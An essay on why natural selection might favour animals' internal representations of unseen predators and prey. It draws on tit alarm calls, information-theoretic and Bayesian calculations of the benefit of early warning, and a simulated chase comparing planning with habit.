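# Why evolution might favour internal representations of absent things, and whether crude early ones could have been useful

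## What is it to represent something that is not there?

Animals sometimes respond to predators or prey that they cannot see, hear or smell. The Japanese tit, a small songbird, has an alarm call that it gives only when it meets a snake, and other tits act on the call before they have seen anything. Kyoto University's *Visualizing danger from songbird warning calls* (2018) reports that a tit that hears the call inside the nest cavity flees at once, while a tit outside looks at the ground near the nesting tree, as if searching for a snake. If the bird is in fact searching for a snake, and the call does not just make it look down, then some state inside the bird carries information that did not come from its eyes.

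One explanation for internal representations of absent things is that natural selection favoured the capacity for them because an animal with information about an unseen predator can respond sooner when the predator appears, and so is more likely to survive. The main objection is that the first such representations must have been vague or unreliable, and it isn't obvious that a vague inkling of a snake is worth having. To weigh either claim, we need to know what kind of state is meant, because people use the word "representation" for several rather different kinds.

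### Stand-ins

The philosopher John Haugeland understood a representation as something that "stands in" for a feature of the environment that is no longer perceived. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) builds on this idea. As a working definition, then, a representation of an absent thing is an internal state that carries information about something the senses are not currently detecting, and that guides behaviour.

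A digital camera fails the first half of the definition because its inputs wholly determine its internal states. It holds no information about the scene beyond what the light delivered. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, but they fail the second half because they don't guide anything the tree does.

Anticipation is a wider notion. It means preparing for an event before perceiving it, with or without representing it. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, gives the example of a squirrel storing food for the winter. He takes this to be an instinctive routine because a squirrel keeps gathering until the urge passes, even if somebody fills its stores. On his account, the squirrel prepares for winter without representing it.

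Gärdenfors treats representation as whatever an animal adds to its sensory input, and he illustrates this by comparing a snake with a cat. A snake strikes a mouse by sight or by sensing heat, finds the bitten mouse by smell, then finds its head by touch in order to swallow it. The snake uses these senses one after another without combining them. Even if the mouse dies in front of it, the snake follows the scent trail to reach it. The snake probably has no representation of the mouse, but a cat does. The cat combines its senses, expects a mouse that ran behind a curtain to come out at the other side, and waits at a mouse-hole with no mouse in view.

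Gärdenfors divides representations into cued and detached ones. Something in the current or recent situation triggers a cued representation, as when a cat hears crunching in a closet and expects a mouse there, whether or not there is one. A detached representation needs no trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves, and comes back to fish for termites with it. This seems hard to explain unless the chimpanzee had some representation of the tool before it existed. Gärdenfors allows for degrees of detachment.

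By this test the tit's snake state is cued, since a call has just set it off. An animal with only cued representations needs a state that a rustle or a call can switch on and that lasts long enough to be useful. It doesn't need to be able to bring snakes to mind unprompted, so its ability looks like a much smaller thing to evolve than the chimpanzee's.

### Putting a number on it

Marstaller and colleagues turn the stand-in idea into a quantity. They treat the environment, the sensors and the internal states of an agent as three random variables, E, S and M, and define representation as

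R = H(E:M|S)

The H comes from information theory, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Two variables share information to the extent that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. R is the information that the internal states share with the environment beyond what the sensors supply. The same quantity can take the form of a difference:

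R = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

This is how much reading the internal states reduces the uncertainty about the world that remains after reading the sensors.

Suppose a mouse is hiding to the left or the right of a rock, with equal probability, and the sensors are silent. The uncertainty is one bit. Now give the animal a single memory unit with two settings, "left" and "right". If the unit is correct every time, no uncertainty remains and R is 1 bit. If it is correct 75% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

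−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bit

and R is about 0.19 bit. At 50% the unit is a coin toss and R is 0. Notice how quickly the information drains away: a unit halfway between guessing and certainty carries less than a fifth of a bit. But bits are not the same thing as benefits. An animal that follows the 75% unit looks on the correct side first three times out of four instead of two, which could be worth a good deal if mice are scarce and a wrong guess lets the mouse escape.

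If the mouse is in plain view, R is 0 whatever the memory unit holds, because the sensors already give the mouse's position. This is how the definition excludes the camera. When the mouse is hidden, a unit that is always wrong still scores a full bit, because anyone who knew it was reversed could work out the mouse's position from it. But an animal that went where the unit pointed would miss the mouse every time. So R measures the information available inside the animal, not how well the animal uses it. Marstaller and colleagues accept this, and test whether R correlates with success in simulated creatures that evolve to catch or avoid falling blocks.

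R is also stricter than Gärdenfors's notion of representation. While the alarm call is sounding, the call is part of S. If the tit's internal state depends only on that sound, it adds nothing to the sensors and R is 0, even if the state is specific to snakes. R rises above 0 if the state persists after the call stops. R also excludes information about what snakes look like in general, because that doesn't vary between occasions and so there is no uncertainty to reduce. Gärdenfors counts inferring a snake from a call as representation even while the call is sounding. The working definition does too, because the senses are reporting a call and not a snake. R therefore captures memory and context well but misses some of what an animal can learn from a cue it is still hearing.

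Both accounts allow for error. Marstaller and colleagues say that sensor readings always correlate truthfully with the environment, whereas representations can misrepresent it. Gärdenfors gives the example of a monkey that imagines a branch where there is none and is "soon a dead monkey". He concludes that, in the long run, selection will make the inner world agree sufficiently with the outer one. That may well be right, but the objection about crude beginnings concerns the short run, so his conclusion doesn't do much to answer it.

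### Four different states

After an alarm call, an animal might be in any of four states, and it's easy to produce evidence for one and draw conclusions about another.

The least demanding possibility is heightened readiness, which is not specific to snakes. The bird stops feeding, tenses, and will react faster to whatever turns up next, whether that is a snake, a crow or a falling branch.

Expecting a particular kind of thing is more than this. A bird that expects a snake becomes quicker to notice snakes, or things that resemble them, but not other things. Suzuki (2018) attributes this state to the tits in *Alarm calls evoke a visual search image of a predator in birds*, and it's why he tested them with a stick that moved like a snake.

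An animal may also track a particular hidden object. The cat at the mouse-hole is waiting for the mouse that went in. A tit might do the same after watching a snake slide behind a trunk, but a snake alarm alone doesn't give it a particular snake to track.

The last is simulation of alternative futures, in which the animal works out internally what would follow from attacking the snake or from keeping away before it does either. Gärdenfors traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of an organism carrying in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions. Choosing an action this way is planning. Gärdenfors sets a demanding criterion for planning, which requires the animal to represent a starting situation and a goal, and to be able to generate a partially ordered set of its own actions that leads from one to the other. Its representations of the goal and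 the actions must also be detached.

The measure R can separate some of these. Suppose there is no predator half the time, a snake a quarter of the time, and a crow a quarter of the time, and the bird's senses give no information about which is the case. The total uncertainty is 1.5 bits. A state of readiness that perfectly matched the presence of danger would carry 1 bit, and one that also distinguished snakes from crows would carry all 1.5. Marstaller and colleagues similarly calculate a separate R for each feature of their simulated world, such as whether a block is large or small and whether it is on the left or right. Simulation is harder to capture because R compares internal states with the environment as it is. A future that the animal considers and rejects never becomes part of the environment, so a high R is not evidence of planning.

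The tit's two responses show how easy it is to confuse these states. Suzuki takes the difference between fleeing the cavity and searching the ground as a sign that the bird retrieves an image of a snake and then decides what to do about it. He could be right, but two fixed rules, "in the cavity, leave" and "outside, look down", would produce the same responses without the bird expecting a snake or weighing alternatives. Supporting his reading over the fixed rules requires a test like the one with the stick.

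### Function and conscious imagery

The evolutionary argument doesn't require the bird to have a picture in its mind's eye, although words like "image" and "visualizing" suggest one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* uses an analogy to distinguish the experience of having an image from the representation that underlies that experience. A box has a crude picture of a rabbit on its surface. The picture could come from a slide projector inside the box or from a computer switching pixels on and off according to strings of 0s and 1s, and we can't tell which by looking at the picture.

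Many psychologists and philosophers now define imagery without mentioning experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* defines it as perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. On this definition, if someone's visual cortex represents a triangle while there is no triangle on the retina, that person has mental imagery, even if they experience nothing. Their reasoning is that perception can be unconscious, and there is no reason to require consciousness for imagery if perception doesn't require it. People with blindsight, for example, are not aware of what is in front of their eyes, yet it still influences their behaviour. Some people with aphantasia, who have (or at least report) no conscious imagery, also seem to have unconscious imagery.

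A representation of an absent thing can be less than imagery even in this functional sense, since it need not involve the perceptual parts of the brain or resemble seeing. One memory unit set to "left" would be enough. Gärdenfors also does not assume that the animal is aware. The argument concerns what the state does, and a state that turns a bird's head towards an approaching snake has the same effect on the bird's survival whether or not it feels like anything to be in that state.

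### Selection for and selection of

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that the variation affects how many offspring they leave, and that offspring inherit it. It doesn't require that less successful individuals die young. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) demonstrates this with a computer game in which each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one. No ball dies, and after seven generations there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. Similarly, selection can favour tits that anticipate snakes even if they raise only slightly more chicks than tits that don't.

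It is harder to say what selection was for. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains the problem with a child's toy, which Luque describes as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There has been selection of green balls but selection for smallness, because their size is what got them to the bottom.

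Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini have objected, as Luque reports, that if two traits always occur together, nothing in the process distinguishes selection for one from selection for the other. A possible reply is that a small red ball dropped into the toy would fall to the base, and a large green one would stick near the top, even if nobody ever makes such balls. Two traits may be very hard to separate in a living animal, which makes it hard to find out which one caused its success, but there is still a fact about which one did.

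Representations of absent things could easily be by-products of other traits. Perhaps the birds that remember an alarm call for longest also have the sharpest hearing, and their hearing is what saves them. Or perhaps nervous activity simply takes a few seconds to die down after a call, leaving a trace in the brain that correlates with a nearby snake. R would be above zero for that trace even though nothing in the bird uses it. If selection favoured representation because it is useful, then a bird without the state, but with the same hearing and general jumpiness, would on average leave fewer descendants.

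## Why would anticipating an unseen predator or prey help an animal survive?

The argument that selection favours anticipation has five premises:

1. Predators and prey are often hidden at a time when an animal could still do something about them.
2. Some cues, such as a smell or an alarm call, make a hidden animal more likely to be there.
3. An animal that prepares when it perceives a cue responds sooner when the predator or prey appears, or responds in a better way.
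4. Small improvements in the timing or choice of a response affect how many offspring an animal leaves.
5. Animals differ in their capacity to prepare, and their offspring inherit some of the difference.

If all five premises are true, selection favours the capacity to prepare, unless its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The premises are empirical except for the third, which is partly mathematical because a warning must shorten an animal's response if the animal weighs evidence in a certain way. Whether animals do weigh evidence that way is an empirical question.

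The first two premises are hardly controversial, since predators and prey have good reason to hide from each other. Wooster, Whiting and colleagues collect suggestive evidence for the fourth in *Predator-Prey Interactions as Drivers of Cognitive Evolution*. African striped mice with better cognitive abilities react faster to the silhouette of a predator and survive longer in the wild. Pheasants with better spatial memory are better at avoiding predators. But the mice can see the silhouette, so they are evidence for the value of fast reactions, not anticipation. Good health might also explain why some mice are quicker, cleverer and longer-lived than others.

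The evidence for the fifth premise is less direct. Wooster and colleagues report that when predatory curly-tailed lizards arrived on small Caribbean islands, the brown anoles there became less bold and spent more time in trees. The anoles might have learned to do this, or the predators might have eaten the bold ones, but neither would necessarily mean that the next generation inherited the caution. Still, dog breeders have long changed the temperament of dogs, so it would be surprising if readiness for danger were not heritable at all.

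Anticipation requires brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. Prey species that have evolved armour or spines tend to have smaller brains, as we'd expect if cleverness about predators is less useful to an animal that is hard to eat.

### Responding sooner

In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*, Spencer described the evolution of mind as a growing correspondence between changes inside an organism and changes outside it, extending to more and more distant things. A polyp doesn't stir until something touches it. An animal with a small light-sensitive patch can respond to the shadow of a body that is about to touch it, so its vision is little more than "anticipatory touch". Better eyes, ears and noses let animals respond to things further away.

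They also extend it in time, because distant things take longer to arrive. Spencer notes that a hawk's pursuit of a heron involves a longer sequence of actions than a heron's pursuit of a fish, chiefly because a heron sees further than a fish. Some animals also act on things they can't currently sense. A chased animal may run to a refuge that is out of view, and a dog hides a bone for when it is hungry again. Each of these extensions lets the organism obtain food and avoid danger in more cases.

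The animal benefits mostly by finding out about the predator or prey sooner. A sharper eye provides this benefit just as well as a better memory does, and it needn't involve representing absent things. So Spencer's reasoning supports every improvement that gives the animal information earlier, not just internal representation.

Spencer's account of smell is more relevant to how anticipation might have begun in a crude form. He imagines an organism whose whole body is faintly sensitive to odours. It couldn't tell the direction or distance of what it smelled, and could at most enter "some state of readiness" to seize prey or avoid an enemy. Spencer offers this as a supposition and says he hasn't come across any experiments on it. It's a good description of what an early form of anticipation might have been like, but it isn't evidence that one existed.

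Spencer later applied the same scale to imagination. In *The Principles of Sociology* (1898), he described invention as extending the correspondence from the actual to the potential. He also used the scale to rank human peoples, based largely on travellers' anecdotes, but the argument about predators does not depend on that ranking.

### Trying things out safely

Another benefit is that an animal can find out what an action would lead to without performing it. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, divided thought into three steps: translating external events into symbols, working from those symbols to other symbols, and translating the result back into events. He thought machines could do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations in the same way. Craik defined a model as something that works in the same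 way as the thing it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time.

A model can be cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. The designers of the *Queen Mary* tested a small model in a tank instead of building several ocean liners. Craik suggested that animals gain a similar advantage on a more restricted scale, because they can represent danger before it comes and avoid it instead of going through "repeated bitter experience".

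Craik's well-known sentence about the small-scale model combines this benefit with Spencer's. The organism can "try out various alternatives", and it can also react to situations before they arise. An animal can have one benefit without the other. A mouse with only one escape route gains from knowing about a stoat early, though it has no alternatives to compare. A mouse that compares three routes may choose the best one but start running too late. Craik also accepted that every model must break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates, but he didn't say how bad a model could be and still be worth having. He died at 31, before he could develop the idea in any detail (Williams, 2017).

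Karl Popper described the safety benefit as letting our hypotheses die in our stead. Critical Rationalism's *Summary of Popper's lectures at the LSE* lists "Killing bad ideas before they kill us" as a topic. Popper held that all organisms solve problems by trial and error, "from the amoeba to Einstein" in the phrase quoted by The New York Review of Books. He called this theory of knowledge "evolutionary epistemology", a term he took from Donald Campbell, according to *Popper and Darwinism* (2010).

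Popper was mainly interested in science, however. *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (Popper, 1968) draws a close analogy between the growth of knowledge and the evolution of plants and animals, but the knowledge it discusses consists of theories, problems and arguments that exist outside anyone's head. A scientist can publish a theory for other people to criticise, but a tit can't do this with its expectation of a snake. So we need a further argument to get from Popper's benefit to one that a bird could have.

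Richard Dawkins gave one answer in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Learning by trial and error takes time and energy, and the errors can be fatal, so an animal that simulates its options has an advantage over one that must try them. Dawkins thought simulation was safer and faster than trial and error, but that doesn't necessarily mean the animal would react more quickly to an approaching hawk.

Daniel Dennett turned the idea into a classification in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). His Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and selection eliminates those whose behaviour is bad. Skinnerian creatures try different actions and repeat the ones that work. Popperian creatures first test possible actions against an inner stand-in for the environment and reject the worst. Suppose one of two paths to a burrow leads past a stoat. A Skinnerian mouse can learn to avoid that path by taking it and surviving.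 A Popperian mouse might rule the path out beforehand, provided its inner stand-in includes the stoat.

Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, argue that the ability to imagine specific future events is useful because it makes behaviour flexible in novel situations. Their example is somebody who prepares for a job interview by imagining the questions and possible answers. On their view, memory can be adaptive only if it contributes to future survival. As evidence that memory and foresight are linked, they cite people with amnesia, some of whom can't say what happened yesterday or what might happen tomorrow.

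They distinguish this from simpler kinds of anticipation. An animal that has learned that a sound precedes food can prepare for the food, but only when it hears the sound. General knowledge is more flexible because an animal can apply what it learned in one context to another, and imagining a particular event is more flexible still. Suddendorf and Corballis stress that inflexible mechanisms are often good enough, as with a hibernating animal that hoards food before its first winter. A cued expectation of a snake is one of the simpler kinds, so flexibility in novel situations probably isn't what made the first such expectations useful. Safe trial probably isn't either, because it requires the animal to work through at least one alternative. Responding sooner is therefore the best candidate for the benefit at the earliest stages, and we can calculate how large that benefit might be.

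### How much time does a warning save?

Imagine a mouse that is deciding whether there is a predator in the grass. Its prior odds are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. Each new piece of evidence, such as a movement or a patch of fur, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if a predator is there than if it isn't. This is Bayes' theorem. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

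log odds now = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose that, when a predator really is there, evidence for it accumulates at a steady average rate, and that the mouse flees once its log odds reach a threshold. The mouse starts at its log prior odds and has to cover the distance from there to the threshold, so

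mean decision time = (threshold − log prior odds) / rate of evidence

Evidence is noisy, so the mouse will sometimes be quicker than this and sometimes slower.

Let the threshold be odds of 1:20. The mouse then flees while a predator is still unlikely, which makes sense if staying when there is a predator is about twenty times as costly as fleeing when there isn't. Let the evidence come in at 10 nats a second. If the prior probability of a predator is 0.001, the prior odds are 1:999, and the mean decision time is

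(ln(1/20) − ln(1/999)) / 10 = (−3.00 + 6.91) / 10 ≈ 0.39 s

Now suppose the mouse has just heard a rustle that raises the probability to 0.01. The prior odds become 1:99, and the time falls to

(ln(1/20) − ln(1/99)) / 10 = (−3.00 + 4.60) / 10 ≈ 0.16 s

After hearing the rustle, the mouse starts to flee 0.23 seconds sooner, while a predator running at 10 metres a second is 2.3 metres further away. That seems like a lot for a cue that still leaves a 99% chance that there is no predator.

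Subtracting one decision time from the other gives a simpler expression for the saving:

time saved = ln(factor by which the cue multiplies the odds) / rate of evidence

The time saved does not depend on the threshold, or on how long nerves and muscles need to carry out the decision, as long as that delay is the same with and without the cue. It depends mostly on how quickly the evidence comes in. If the predator is well camouflaged and supplies only 1 nat a second, the same rustle saves 2.3 seconds. If it is in plain view and supplies 100 nats a second, the rustle saves about 0.02 seconds, or 23 centimetres. So a warning is most valuable when the animal would otherwise take a long time to work out what it is looking at.

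The formula also shows when an animal should act on the cue alone. If a cue raises the probability to 0.05, the odds are 1:19, which is past the threshold, so the mouse should run without waiting to see anything. The tit likewise acts on the cue alone when it leaves its nest cavity at the sound of a snake alarm.

The fastest real escapes are too quick to be shortened by 0.23 seconds. A fish startled by a sudden sound begins to turn away within roughly one or two hundredths of a second, using a pair of giant neurons called Mauthner cells. A circuit like that responds to an abrupt stimulus without waiting for more evidence. Escapes from things that are harder to see fit the model better. In *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, Evans and colleagues (2018) showed mice a dark spot expanding overhead and found that they took longer to flee when the spot had lower contrast,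 as we'd expect if weaker evidence takes longer to reach a threshold. This doesn't establish that a rustle shifts the starting point, and the 10 nats a second in the example is only an assumption.

### Where in an encounter does the gain fall?

*The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes the stages that Fanselow and Lester proposed for encounters with predators. In the first stage, the animal is somewhere safe, such as its nest. In the pre-encounter stage, it has gone somewhere risky, as when a bird leaves the nest for the forest floor, but has not detected any threat. The post-encounter stage begins when it detects a predator that is not yet attacking. In the last stage, called circa-strike, the predator is in pursuit.

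The saving of 0.23 seconds comes at the transition from pre-encounter to post-encounter, when the cue has arrived and the animal is working out whether there is a predator. Once the predator is charging, there is very little left to work out, and Mobbs and colleagues attribute the animal's response to fast defensive reflexes. Preparation can still matter during an attack, but mainly through what the animal did beforehand, such as staying near its burrow.

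Simulating possible encounters lets an animal try out responses safely, but it takes time. Mobbs and colleagues place this simulation before the encounter, when the animal has the most time. An animal that works out in advance that a clearing is dangerous can stay away from it, and then it doesn't matter how quickly it would have reacted there.

A model by Lima and Dill, which Mobbs and colleagues also present, makes it possible to compare these gains. The probability that a predator kills an animal over some period is

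P = 1 − exp(−αdT)

where α is the rate of encounters with predators, T is the time that the animal spends at risk, and d is the probability that it dies in any one encounter. Avoiding the clearing lowers α or T. A quicker response lowers d, which has its own formula:

d = [p(1 − a)(1 − i₁)(1 − e₁) + q(1 − i₂)(1 − e₂)](1 − e₃)

Here p is the probability that the prey detects the predator first, and q is the probability that the predator detects the prey first. If the prey detects the predator first, it has a chance a of avoiding the predator altogether. The i terms are the chances that the predator ignores the prey, and e₁ and e₂ are the chances that the prey escapes an attack. The subscripts 1 and 2 indicate which animal detected the other first. The chance of getting away after capture is e₃.

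As an example with invented numbers, let p, q and a all be 0.5, and let predators ignore a fifth of the prey they could attack. Prey escape 80% of attacks if they saw the predator first and 50% if they didn't (e₂), and one captive in ten breaks free. Then d is 0.216, and an animal that can expect two encounters in a season has a 35% chance of dying in one of them. If a head start of a fraction of a second raises e₂ from 50% to 60%, d falls to 0.18 and the risk over the season falls to 30%. Selection can act strongly on a difference of five percentage points. However, we don't know that 0.23 seconds would raise e₂ by ten points, and for most species the effect will depend on the distance to the nearest cover.

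### Life and dinner

The same calculation applies to a predator waiting for prey. If a cat at a mouse-hole recognises the mouse 0.23 seconds sooner, it can pounce that much sooner. A mouse running at 2 metres a second covers almost half a metre in that time, which might be enough to get it back to the hole.

But predators and prey have different amounts at stake. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in *Arms Races Between and Within Species* (1979). If a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit can lose its life, while the fox risks only a meal. Wooster and colleagues likewise describe selection on predators and prey as substantially asymmetric. If this is right, the ability to anticipate predators should evolve more readily than the ability to anticipate prey, other things being equal.

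I think other things often aren't equal, because the principle concerns a single chase and selection adds up all of them.

Suppose that losing a chase reduces a fox's expected future offspring by 2% and a rabbit's by 100%. Losing is then fifty times worse for the rabbit. But if there are fifty rabbits for every fox, the average fox is in fifty times as many chases as the average rabbit, so a small improvement in the chance of winning a chase benefits both equally. The consequences for the fox also vary. Wooster and colleagues suggest that selection on predators may be stronger when prey are scarce, because each failed hunt then matters more. Some prey can also injure or kill their attackers.

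Predators and prey may benefit from anticipation in different ways. A predator often decides when and where a hunt begins, so it can benefit from choosing a good place to wait. Prey have less control over the timing, so more depends on how quickly they respond.

### A lower threshold would save the same time

The formula for decision time doesn't require the mouse to represent a predator. It uses only the difference between the threshold and the log prior odds, so lowering the threshold has the same effect as raising the log prior odds by the same amount. If the rustle leaves the mouse's prior odds alone but lowers its threshold from 1:20 to about 1:200, the mouse again flees 0.23 seconds sooner. An observer who only timed escapes couldn't tell a mouse that had become more confident that there was a stoat from one that had merely become jumpier.

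A mouse that was always this jumpy would waste a lot of time on false alarms, so the threshold should fall only after a cue. Even then, a general alertness that isn't specific to stoats could lower it. The five premises therefore support selection for anticipation, and the derivation shows that the benefit could be large. To explain why an animal would represent a stoat in particular, we need circumstances in which doing so would serve it better than jumpiness or a suitable reflex or habit.

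## When is a model of the absent thing better than a reflex or a habit?

A mouse has a primed reflex if a rustle makes it quicker to flee without making it expect a stoat. A mouse that has always got home safely by running along a wall can do so again out of habit, without considering where the stoat is. If the mouse has only one burrow, either the reflex or the habit may work as well as representing the stoat.

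### Using the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that designers of intelligent machines resorted to representation far too readily. A typical robot of the time built a description of its surroundings, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that instead run several "activity producers" in parallel. Each connects perception directly to action and communicates little with the others. One might keep the robot from hitting things while another makes it wander. The robots operated in ordinary offices without supervision. A robot that can see the chairs around it doesn't need an internal map of them, which would be out of date whenever someone moved a chair.

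Some animals seem to work in a similar way. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Efficient Cognition* gives the example of a female cricket, who finds a chirping male without calculating where he is. The positions of her sense organs create patterns in the sound she receives, which steer her towards him.

But the chairs are in front of the robot, and the male is within earshot. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied to Brooks that approaches like his succeed on problems where the environment keeps supplying the necessary information. They contrasted these with "representation-hungry" problems, some of which require an agent to deal with things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Others depend on properties with no simple physical sign, as when someone has to pick out everything valuable in a room.

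A problem isn't representation-hungry just because it involves something absent, such as an unseen stoat. Gärdenfors's snake finds a mouse it can't see by following a scent trail, so it doesn't need to represent the mouse. It matters more whether the best action depends on something the animal can't tell from its present sensations.

We can make this precise using S for what the animal senses and M for its internal state, as before. The best average payoff from a reflex, for a given S, is

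max over actions of E[payoff | S]

where E stands for the expected value. If the animal also uses its internal state, it can get

average over M of (max over actions of E[payoff | S, M])

If we ignore the resources M requires, the second quantity is never smaller than the first. It is larger only if M sometimes changes which action is best.

Suppose a stoat slips behind a log, equally likely to go to either end, and a mouse has to run for cover. If the mouse runs to the stoat's end, it dies half the time, and if it runs to the other end, it is safe. A mouse with a burrow at only one end survives 75% of the time, whether or not it remembers which way the stoat went. Adding a burrow at the other end raises survival to 100% for a mouse that remembers, but leaves it at 75% for one that has forgotten.

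A sceptic could fairly call this memory a primed reflex too, because seeing the stoat go left has primed the mouse to run right. But the priming now carries information about where the unseen stoat is and guides what the mouse does, so it also fits the working definition of a representation. If a reflex needs this kind of priming to succeed, the sceptic and the defender of representation mostly disagree about what to call it.

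### One state with several uses

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more general account in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). He argued that the function of cognition is to help an animal deal with environmental complexity, by which he meant variation in the conditions it faces. For example, if stoats come from different directions, a mouse needs several ways to escape instead of one, and a way of telling which to use. This helps explain why flexible behaviour evolves, but a large enough collection of reflexes is also flexible.

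Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) is more specific about what representation adds. The simplest detectors connect one cue to one response. A cockroach runs from a puff of air, which generally works because a lunging toad makes one. But predators and prey evolve to hide or fake the cues that others rely on, and an animal that uses several cues is harder to fool. Sterelny also describes "decoupled" representations, which track some feature of the world without being tied to a particular response, so they can lead to different actions in different circumstances. This differs from Gärdenfors's detachment, which means that a representation needs no current trigger.

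The tit's snake state might be decoupled even though an alarm call triggers it. Suppose the same state makes the bird leave the nest cavity, search the ground from outside, or delay a visit to its chicks, depending on where it is and what it was doing. Then anything else the bird learns about snakes can affect all of these decisions, whereas a bird with separate reflexes would have to modify each reflex.

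Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny give reasons to expect representation in variable and hostile surroundings. But we can't tell from these reasons how much better an animal that represents absent things would do than one with good habits, or in what sort of landscape.

### Planning against habit in a simulated chase

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compares planning with habit in a simulated chase. The prey starts at the middle of one side of a 15-by-15 grid and has to reach safety on the opposite side, at least fourteen moves away. The predator starts at a random position, pursues the prey on 75% of its moves and moves randomly on the rest. On average, it is one and a half times as fast as the prey.

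Before each move, the planning prey imagines a move, simulates the predator's response, and repeats this to build a branching tree of possible futures. It then makes a real move, usually the one with the best expected result, and plans again once the predator has moved. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing program AlphaZero also uses. If the predator is out of sight, the prey keeps track of the positions the predator could have reached and draws from these in its simulations. It simulates at most 5,000 states per decision. With four directions to choose from at each step, looking six moves ahead already takes 4⁶ = 4,096 states, so the prey can't plan all the way from its starting point to safety.

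The habit prey chooses from a library of complete routes, favouring those that have worked well before, and follows the chosen route to the end whatever the predator does. Mugan and MacIver filled the library with routes that the planner had survived on at its highest setting, so that habit wouldn't lose merely because it started with worse knowledge. If the prey could see the predator at the start, its library contained only routes that had succeeded against a predator starting from that position.

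The chase first took place on an open grid, where the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often, and simulating more states helped more at longer ranges. But most of the successful routes followed the edges of the grid, and prey that used those routes by habit survived about as often as prey that planned. Planning was a good way to discover these routes, but the prey could follow them without it.

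Next they added obstacles. The prey could now see any distance unless something was in the way, and the same obstacles could hide it from the predator. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by entropy. If p is the share of cells that contain obstacles, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

They generated twenty grids at each of ten levels of clutter:

| Clutter | Entropy | Average number of obstacles, out of 225 cells | Successful routes | Survival |
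|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0 to 13 | Mostly alike | No significant difference |
| Middling | 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 to 35 | Varied | Planning better than habit |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 45 to 75 | Mostly alike | No significant difference |

Middling clutter here means that obstacles occupy only about 9% to 16% of the cells, not half of them, as an entropy of 0.5 might suggest. There was no significant difference in the other grids, but planning may still have had a benefit there that was too small for the tests to detect.

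This pattern is fairly intuitive, because keeping to the edge of an open grid works against most pursuits, and a very crowded grid has few ways through. In between, several routes might succeed, and the best one depends on what the predator does next. Planning prey hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay concealed, and used diversions to get past the predator. If a route worked because the predator went left, an animal that repeats it when the predator goes right may run straight into the predator.

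Even in these grids, the prey didn't have to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver gave each cell a score called eigenvector centrality, which is high if the cell connects to other well-connected cells. A hybrid prey relied on habit in poorly connected places and planned when entering or crossing well-connected ones. Its survival rate did not differ significantly from the full-time planner's.

The habit in this experiment is a weak comparison, however, because the prey can't respond to the predator at all once it has set off. A real mouse running along a wall would presumably turn round if it met a stoat. A fairer comparison would be a table listing a good move for each combination of prey and predator positions, which for one grid would need at most 225 × 225 ≈ 50,000 entries. Because the predator follows a fixed strategy, a prey with a good table could probably do about as well as the planner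 whenever the predator is in view. So the experiment is good evidence that adjusting to the predator helps in moderate clutter, but not that internal simulation is the only way to adjust. Planning would still have an advantage in a new place once the animal had learned its layout, because a reflexive animal might have to learn thousands of new responses by getting into danger.

### What happens when the prey can't see far

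Mugan and MacIver also shortened the prey's vision in the thirty grids where its successful routes had been most varied. When the planner could see only one, three or five cells ahead, it survived much less often and did not do significantly better than habit prey with long vision. It also stopped showing complex behaviours such as hiding. These trials were especially hard because the predator could see further than the prey.

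The planner still had an accurate model of how the predator moved, but it did not see the predator often. Since some of the predator's moves are random, the number of places it could be grows quickly once it is out of view. In an example plotted in Mugan and MacIver's supplement, no cell has more than about a 30% chance of containing the predator two moves after the last sighting, or more than about 20% after six moves. The planner has to choose a move that is good on average across these positions, and that move may be a bad one given where the predator actually is.

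For instance, suppose the prey survives 90% of the time if it dodges away from the predator and 10% of the time if it dodges towards it. If the prey knows which side the predator is on, its chance of survival is 90%. If the predator is equally likely to be on either side, that chance is 50% whichever way the prey dodges. Simulating more futures won't help, because the simulations contain no information about which side the predator is on.

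The planning prey can both simulate alternatives and keep track of a hidden predator, while the habit prey can do neither, so comparing them doesn't show how much each ability helped. The trials with short vision suggest that most of the benefit came from simulating what a recently seen predator would do next. This is evidence that representing possible futures is useful, but much weaker evidence that it is useful to represent a predator that has been out of sight for some time.

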